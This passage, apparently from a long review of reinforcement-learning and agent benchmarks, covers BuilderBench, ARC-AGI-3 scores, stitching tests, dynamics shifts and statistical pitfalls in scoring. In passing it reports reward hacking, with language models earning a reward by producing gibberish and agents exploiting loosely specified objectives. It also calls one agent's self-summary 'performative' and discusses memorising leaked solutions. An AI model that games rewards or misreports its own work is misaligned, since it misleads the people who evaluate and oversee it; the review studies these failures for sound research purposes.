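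In the original experiments, success fell as the number of cubes and the complexity of the structures grew, and every algorithm scored zero on tasks with more than four cubes. PPO and RND did much better than soft actor-critic and contrastive learning, even though the latter two made more updates to their networks. The developers don't know why, and they list network size among the possible reasons for the failures on complex tasks. The waypoint method of Park, Son and colleagues stacked five cubes, so four isn't a fixed limit, but a plain stack is one of the easy structures.

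A second set of experiments is closer to unsupervised reinforcement learning. The agent explores without knowing any of the tasks, and its policy then receives a target structure as a goal. The developers tried four methods:

- Sampling for learnability (SFL) practises the goals on which success varies most. If the agent reaches a goal with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a goal it reaches half the time, 0.09 at 90%, and 0 for a goal it always or never reaches.
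- MEGA prefers goals in places the agent has seldom visited. A state that the agent has visited a tenth as often is ten times as likely to become a goal.
- Upside-down reinforcement learning learns by hindsight relabelling, with MEGA choosing the goals for collecting data.
- RND adds its curiosity bonus, again with goals from MEGA.

MEGA completed both one-cube tasks and improved on the two-cube tasks during training. With three cubes, MEGA and SFL had almost no success. One likely obstacle is that both choose goals from states the agent has already visited. The agent can't practise building a T that stands until it has built one by chance, so to pass the test it would have to generalise from other structures. The developers call these experiments preliminary, and the algorithms may do better with more training or larger networks.

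### Language models with a ready-made planner

In the original version of BuilderBench, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read task descriptions and wrote plans in words, without moving any blocks. Neither wrote a correct plan for any of the five tasks the developers tried. The revised version lets language models act, and the developers tested agents based on GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were among the strongest models in March 2026.

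At each step, the model receives a table with the position and angle of every cube and outputs a command. The command can move the gripper a small step or call a ready-made planner to pick up a cube and put it down at a given position and angle. One type of agent reasons in writing before each action, has a single episode and sees up to 16 earlier steps. Another, called Reflexion, has three episodes. It sees only the last five steps directly, but it carries a summary of what it has tried and learned into the next episode.

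The Reflexion agents averaged more than 90% on the easy tasks. On the hard tasks, Reflexion with Gemini 3 Flash did best, solving 2 out of 27, and nearly all the other agents solved none. Gemini's lead comes from only two tasks, which is little evidence that it builds better than the other models.

Much of the language models' success on easy tasks is due to the planner, which leaves them only to put the moves in the right order. These tasks remain difficult for agents trained from scratch. But the planner was also available for the hard tasks, and in principle it could build the T-block with three placement commands, one of which sets the base at 45 degrees. The models evidently had trouble coming up with the solutions to the hard tasks.

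Working from text could also handicap the models, since building is a visual task. Ghugare and colleagues think this objection is partly fair, but point out that the models solved easy tasks with up to nine cubes from the same kind of table. The benchmark can also supply images, which these agents didn't use.

### Why the models failed

Ghugare and colleagues studied videos and written summaries of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at four hard tasks. They consider poor exploration the main problem, followed by poor planning and a lack of fine control.

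In the T-block task, Claude noticed that a top cube slid off when only half its width rested on the base. It guessed that the second top cube would hold the first in place and kept trying to place both. By the third episode it had come close to the solution by accident, but it concluded that the structure couldn't stand without support. It settled for holding one of the top cubes in the gripper and considered two out of three cubes in place the best possible result.

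Another task requires two cubes to be in mid-air, one above the other. The agent can stack them on the ground, grip both and lift them together. In its summary, Claude instead proposed that there was an invisible base under the target and planned to test this by putting a cube on it. Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the agents rarely test hypotheses, which seems slightly too strong here because Claude had a hypothesis and a planned test. However, the first episode had already refuted the hypothesis, since a cube in that spot had gone all the way to the ground.

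The planning failures are more basic. When Claude had to pack four cubes into a rotated square, it repeatedly tried to put a cube where another already was, although it had the positions and widths needed to calculate the overlap. It also blamed errors of about 2 centimetres on one orientation of the gripper without checking whether that was the cause. The agents mostly relied on the planner and rarely used fine control to nudge a cube into place. The developers had expected this, because language models aren't trained to output low-level motor commands.

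These are four selected cases from one model, so they illustrate the failures but don't measure how common each is. A written summary may also be a poor record of why an agent acted. In a task about a leaning staircase, Ghugare and colleagues found the summary "performative", with trivial points listed beside important ones.

The agents had some time to experiment. Claude estimated that each placement in the staircase task took 2.8 seconds and that the structure needed about nine placements. At that rate, it could make about 19 placements in each 54-second episode, or nearly 60 across all three episodes.

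### How quickly such results age

Newer models have replaced all three that the developers tested. Ghugare and colleagues have opened a public leaderboard, but as of early December 2026 the newer models appear to have no published BuilderBench scores. The closest guide to how they might do is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that launched in March 2026 and also tests whether agents can learn by experimenting.

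ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, with no explanation of the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed on their first attempt. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

The first two scores in the table below come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The last column is for a setup that keeps the model's own reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes.

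| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores even higher on the standard setup, at 81.2%, according to Faisal. In the setup that preserves reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Within eight months, the best models went from failing almost completely at exploring unfamiliar games to exploring them more efficiently than most people.

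Some agents now do the kind of experimenting that Ghugare and colleagues found missing. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its ideas about a game with short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. It runs offline on a single graphics card with an open-source language model, and it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. A reluctance to experiment therefore isn't a lasting limit of language models.

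The setup may also have held back the BuilderBench agents, which could see at most 16 past steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. More memory might have helped Claude in the four-cube task, where it repeated earlier mistakes. It would probably have helped less with the T-block, because Claude recorded in its summaries that the cube slid off but drew the wrong conclusion.

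High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't guarantee high scores on BuilderBench. ARC Prize notes that the ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, with closed-ended mechanics and goals. Repeating an action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful trial can show whether an idea works. In BuilderBench, a cube may fall off a tower because the idea was wrong or because the gripper knocked it on the way out. Newer models would probably solve more of BuilderBench's hard tasks, especially those that mainly need an insight, but only a new test could show how many.

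### What a public list of tasks can show

BuilderBench publishes its tasks and code, and Ghugare and colleagues warn that methods could reach top scores by memorising solutions without learning to build. This risk already exists for some tasks, because the project's website explains the 45-degree turn, and Ghugare and colleagues show the solutions to all four tasks on which they analysed Claude. A model that has read these pages could build the T-block at the first attempt without discovering the solution itself.

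This makes failures more informative than successes. A model that builds the T-block may have worked out the solution or remembered it, but a model that fails clearly lacks something the task requires, because a leaked solution can only help. Failures on the few structures that the developers couldn't build are less informative, because nobody knows whether a solution exists.

ARC Prize handles the problem by keeping some tasks hidden. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on private and semi-private tasks, to reduce the risk of contamination. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. Contamination may explain some of that gap, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

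Small changes to known tasks could also expose memorisation. Suppose a new target put the centres of the T's top cubes 3 centimetres from the middle of the base instead of 2. Turning the base would no longer work, because its corners are only 2.83 centimetres from the middle. An agent that had memorised the turn would try it anyway, while one that understood why it works would look for another kind of support.

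Ghugare and colleagues are confident that someone could design new structures that a method that relies on memory would fail to build, though they admit that inventing good tasks is hard. They suggest adding new shapes or magnets, or having one agent design tasks for another to solve.

Leaked solutions are less of a problem for agents that learn only by exploring the simulator, because they have never read anything about the tasks. If such an agent built a T-block, that would be strong evidence that the agent had discovered something about balance. Researchers could still tune their algorithms to the 50 public structures, but so far the reward-free agents haven't solved anything harder than the simplest two-cube tasks.

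## What the agents learned and how far the tests show general skill

An agent could pass BuilderBench and other tests without having a general skill. How much a score shows about general skill depends on what the agent trained on, what people chose for it, and how the test relates to both.

| Case | Training signal | Source of data | What people still chose | Behaviour acquired | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
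| Deep contrastive agents | Picking out which goal followed an action | Own practice | Which features define a goal | Walking, vaulting walls, pushing objects | Steps spent at the goal |
| Single-goal agents | The same matching task, with one goal for practice | Own practice | The goal | Pushing, lifting, inserting a peg | Success at that goal |
| Curiosity and skill discovery | Surprise, variety or recognisable behaviour | Own practice | The bonus, and sometimes which differences count | Running, flipping, posing | Fine-tuning on 12 rewarded tasks |
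| OGBench agents | Reaching recorded states | Scripts and robots that could already walk | Data coverage and success criteria | Crossing mazes, moving cubes, pressing buttons | Success at five goals per task |
| Billion-transition agents | The same, with shortened horizons | Much larger scripted datasets | Goal features and horizon length | Solving long light puzzles, some cube rearranging | Five goals on each of four tasks |
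| Meta Motivo | Predicting future states, plus imitation | Simulator practice and human motion | Recordings | Human-like walking, poses and dances | Rewards, poses and motions, against single-task agents |
| One-step FB | Predicting where recorded behaviour leads | Fixed datasets | Code length | One improvement on the recorded behaviour | Rewards and goals in ten domains |
| Language models | Own agreement or confidence | Own answers, after pretraining on human text | Questions and stopping point | More consistent answers, often more accurate at first | Benchmarks with answer keys |
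| BuilderBench's reward-free agents | Reaching goals chosen during practice | Own practice | Target structures | Placing one cube, some progress with two | Building the targets |

### Objectives, data and borrowed behaviour

Much of the odd behaviour in these cases fully satisfies the training objective. The survival humanoid lunged at its target because its critic measured only the time until arrival. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues note that control theory predicts this, since minimising arrival time typically leads to "bang-bang" control, in which the agent pushes as hard as it can and has no incentive to slow down. DIAYN's skills could stay a centimetre apart because its classifier could still distinguish them. Some language models earned UpSkill's reward by producing a different kind of gibberish for each label.

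A close reading of an objective can therefore show which behavior it leaves unspecified, but not what the agent will learn to do. For example, some humanoids trained with the contrastive objective learned to vault over a wall, which few people would have guessed from the formula.

The training data also limited what agents learned, both for a deep network learning from a shallow network's experience and for a humanoid that mostly lay on the floor. More data helps only if the algorithm can use it. On the light puzzles, training on a billion transitions barely improved the results of standard offline algorithms until researchers shortened the horizon.

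Natural-looking behaviour often comes from sources outside the reward-free training. Meta Motivo's human style comes from motion capture, OGBench's ants copy a gait that another agent learned from rewards, and language models start with pretraining on human text. Such sources aren't always necessary. A humanoid trained by contrastive learning with a 16-layer network learned to walk upright without any recordings. But when they are used, it is hard to tell how much of a skill the reward-free objective produced. The best way to find out is to remove one part of the training at a time, as Meta Motivo's developers did when they trained a version on imitation alone.

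### Five kinds of novelty

A test of general skill has to contain something new to the agent.

| Novelty | What changes in the test | Cases that test it |
|---|---|---|
| New goals | A target the agent never practised reaching | BuilderBench's structures, and the few Meta Motivo poses from outside its training recordings |
| New start-goal pairings | A familiar start and a familiar goal that never occurred in one trajectory | OGBench's stitch datasets and light puzzles, and the contrastive ants trained on short trips |
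| New rewards | A scoring rule unknown during pretraining | Meta Motivo and one-step FB, and URLB after fine-tuning |
| New dynamics or bodies | Different mass, friction, motors or limbs | BFM-Zero's move from simulator to robot |
| New environments | A different maze, puzzle or game | Game-trained robots that people steered through a maze, and language models on ARC-AGI-3 |

Some of the best-known results come from tests that are almost the same as training. The main tests of deep contrastive agents draw goals from the training distribution, and single-goal agents are mostly tested on the goal they practised. Test-time reinforcement learning trains language models on the test questions, although one of those models also improved on other benchmarks. These scores show how well an agent learned a task, but they are little evidence of how well it would do on a different one.

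*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to describe how far a test lies from training. It defines the context as everything that stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes, such as the friction, the maze layout or the goal. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another without further practice. For example, it might train with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity is 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction is 1.

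- A test with friction at 0.7 and gravity at 1 is interpolation, because it falls within the training range.
- A test with both at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation. The agent has met each value, but never the two together.
- A test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation.

The light puzzles mostly test combinatorial interpolation, since the agent has seen every button's effect but not every pattern. The T-block is closer to extrapolation for an agent that has never balanced one cube on another. URLB falls outside this framework because its agents train further on the test reward. BFM-Zero's recovery with a weight on the robot's torso also falls outside it, because it depended on a search for a better code.

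Of 55 environments suitable for such tests, 42 varied the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, according to Kirk and colleagues. They asked for more benchmarks with offline data and with changing rewards. OGBench and the humanoid controllers have since partly filled that gap, but an OGBench agent still acts in the same maze where its data was collected.

If an agent trained in one maze failed in a different one, though, that wouldn't show much. Kirk and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect an agent trained from scratch on one level of a complex game to cope with very different levels. The agent can't learn from that one level what might change in others. To test for general navigation skill, researchers would have to train one agent in many mazes and test it on layouts held back from training.

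### Stitching as generalisation

Goal-reaching benchmarks are best suited to testing whether an agent can handle new pairings of start and goal. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines stitching as generalisation to pairs whose start and goal the agent has seen separately but never in one trajectory. Suppose one robot patrols the west of a building and another the east, and both pass through the same hall. No trajectory runs from west to east, however long they record, so the algorithm has to work out that the routes connect.

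Ghugare and colleagues built maze datasets like this and tested two imitation methods from the same family as OGBench's GCBC. Both struggled to reach goals in another region. They studied one of the methods further and found that ten times as much data hardly helped and extra layers made no difference.

Adding the missing pairs artificially worked better. The algorithm takes a recorded goal, finds a nearby state in another trajectory, and replaces the goal with a state from later in that trajectory. In the building, a step towards the hall becomes an example of how to reach the east wing. This improved both methods on five of six maze tasks. The algorithm needs a measure of which states are close together. That is difficult to define for camera images, although simple pixel distances helped on most of the image tasks tested.

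Larger networks look more useful in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, in which Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained critics instead of imitators. Their agents carry boxes around a small grid, where the researchers can check exactly which states an agent has seen. In one test, the agents practised moving boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a temporal-difference agent almost always succeeded, while Monte Carlo agents did far worse than they had on the practised moves. With four boxes, the temporal-difference agent's success rate fell to 0%.

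In another test, the agents practised with one or more boxes already in place and then had to move all of them. Agents trained with contrastive learning, a Monte Carlo method, still did well at moving four boxes after practising with three. Enlarging the critic narrowed the gap between practice and test performance for both families of methods, and it mattered more than which family was used. This fits the partial stitching that the deep contrastive ants achieved after training on short trips.

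An agent may also fail a stitching test because it reaches an unfamiliar state, even if it could have joined the two routes. In the grid test where it moves several boxes diagonally, it may drop one in the far quarter too early, which leaves an arrangement it has never seen. The other grid test avoids this problem because every state along the way is familiar.

The studies don't establish why size helped critics and not imitators. The grid agents also gathered 500 million transitions of their own, whereas the imitators learned from a fixed dataset. Both studies measure the gap between performance during training and testing. Kirk and colleagues warn against using this gap alone, because an agent that always fails has a gap of zero.

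### Unfamiliar dynamics

A behavioural foundation model learns what its actions lead to. That knowledge still holds when the goal changes, but a heavier body or a more slippery floor can make it wrong. Bobrin and Zisman (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found that forward-backward (FB) representations can't produce reasonable policies across environments with different dynamics, because the policies interfere with one another. They added a Transformer that infers the current dynamics, and gave each kind of dynamics its own region of the space of codes. The resulting model achieved up to twice the returns of the methods they compared it with, and also worked under changes in dynamics that were absent from training.

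Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, keep pretraining the same and change only how the model infers the task. Their method is designed for the worst case within a range of possible changes in dynamics. Although it uses data from a single ordinary environment, it clearly outperformed standard models at imitation when the dynamics shifted. Designing for the worst case could somewhat reduce performance when the dynamics stay the same.

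Jeen trained agents with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested them at 1 times (interpolation) and 2 times (extrapolation). The same distinction applies to BFM-Zero. Li and colleagues varied mass and friction in simulation, aiming for a training range that would include the real robot. BFM-Zero's success on that robot is therefore good evidence of interpolation and weaker evidence that it could handle a larger change.

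None of the nine cases transfers a trained agent to a different body. BFM-Zero reuses Meta Motivo's method but trains new networks for the new robot.

### What can distort a score

A goal that lists only the relevant features can contain part of the solution. OGBench offers versions of its tasks with such goals, a setting Park and colleagues call "supervised". The billion-transition study used goals of this kind. Running the same agents with full-state goals would show how much this helped them.

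Test goals that look new may already be in the training data. The designers of D4RL meant its mazes to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found most of the test pairs of start and goal in the training data, which may be why imitation methods did well there. Researchers can check for this overlap by searching the dataset for the test pairs, or prevent it by recording journeys too short to contain them, as OGBench does. The billion-transition study made its test easier by removing goals that might have required generalisation.

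Settings tuned for each environment can also carry information about the test. In survival reinforcement learning, an agent counts as having arrived after k steps in a row at the goal, and the right k depends on the agent's body. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues measured the exit probability, the chance that an agent is off the goal again after arriving, at the worst moment of the episode. It was about 30% for the arm with k at 4, and still 43% for the humanoid with k at 32. Three values of k were enough for all 12 tasks, but a user with a new robot wouldn't know which one to pick. Fixing one value for all tasks, or choosing it on separate practice tasks, would make the test fairer.

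The exit probability also explains how success rate and time at goal can diverge. If H is the length of the episode, T the average arrival time and p the exit probability, then

average time at goal ≥ (1 − p) × (H − T)

An agent that arrives after 200 of 1,000 steps with an exit probability of 0.43 spends at least 456 steps at the goal. If the exit probability is 1, the guaranteed time is zero, however quickly the agent arrives. The lunging humanoid is an example. Benchmarks can expose such cases by continuing the episode after arrival and reporting both measures. OGBench ends the episode on arrival.

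When researchers choose the test rewards by hand, an agent's average score depends on which ones they choose. Relative to single-task agents, Meta Motivo's smaller controller scored more than twice as high on standing and upright walking as on jumping and rotating, so if the tests had covered only one of these groups, its average would have been very different from 61%. People outside the team could write the test rewards after pretraining ends, and developers could report results for each type of movement.

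A score reported as a percentage of a single-task agent's score also depends on how well that agent performs. Meta Motivo's 61% may understate how well it did what people wanted, since raters found it about as successful as the single-task agents. URLB's percentages could be too high, because a stronger reference algorithm would lower all of them. It would help to publish raw scores and to give the reference agent the same information as the agent being tested, such as the motion recordings.

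### Too few training runs

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They drew small samples from these runs to imitate the 3 to 10 runs that most studies report. The median scores varied so much between samples that an algorithm may be better than a rival with a higher published score. Reliable medians would take 50 to 100 runs, which is impractical for most research groups.

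Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who have only a few runs report a range of plausible values instead of a single number, average the middle half of the scores, and plot the full distribution.

These ranges matter for OGBench because its scores come from only 8 runs, or 4 for image-based tasks. In the teleporter ant maze with exploratory data, HIQL scores 34% and GCIVL 32%. HIQL's runs have a standard deviation of 15 points, so its average is uncertain by about 15/√8, or 5 points, and its 2-point lead is too small to show that it is better. More runs would make the average more precise, but they wouldn't make the five test goals more representative, because every run uses the same five.

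Averaging only the middle half of the scores can hide failures that affect fewer than a quarter of runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. In about two thirds of the experiments, the scores didn't follow a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, and the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't include them.

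If 30% of runs fail, there is a 24% chance that four runs include no failures, and a 6% chance that eight runs include none. When a small set does include a failure, it can distort the average. In the billion-transition study, one of contrastive learning's four runs probably collapsed, which left an average of 76% that doesn't represent any of the runs. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With only four or eight runs, publishing every score would be simpler.

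### Errors in the tasks themselves

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that checks benchmark tasks and ran it on 168 benchmarks, some for leading language models and others from past NeurIPS papers. The agent found critical problems, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong reference answers, in more than a quarter of the tasks.

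No comparable audit of goal-reaching or skill-discovery benchmarks appears to exist. The closest equivalent is the check of D4RL's mazes. Simulated tasks are less prone to wrong answers because a program can measure whether a cube is in place, but they have other weaknesses. Nobody knows whether a few of BuilderBench's structures can be built, and OGBench can count an ant as successful while it is upside down.

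### The case for narrow tests

A benchmark can be useful without measuring general skill, though most of these criticisms assume that it should measure it. Park and colleagues built OGBench for research on algorithms, and chose simulated robots and synthetic data so that they could change one property at a time. Recordings from a working warehouse would mix many difficulties. The researchers note that influential algorithms such as deep Q-networks and PPO began in simulation. They also cite studies of language models in which findings from synthetic data carried over to realistic settings.

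Kirk and colleagues also want researchers to control the important factors in a benchmark, with some details generated at random for variety. They criticise benchmarks that generate every level from a random seed, because researchers then can't isolate the cause of a failure. They recommend benchmarks for specific problems, arguing that generalisation as a whole is too broad a target because a method that copes better with one kind of change may cope worse with another.

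This is a convincing defence of narrow tests for comparing algorithms. Because the box-carrying grid was so simple, it could separate two causes of failed stitching. But even a ranking from one test may not hold on another. QRL had the top score on the giant maze's stitching test when the agent was a point, but scored zero when it was an ant. A claim of general skill needs further evidence. Benchmark designers could collect it without giving up experimental control by keeping the existing datasets and adding a private set of goals, rewards and layouts that nobody can use for tuning, much as ARC Prize does with its games.
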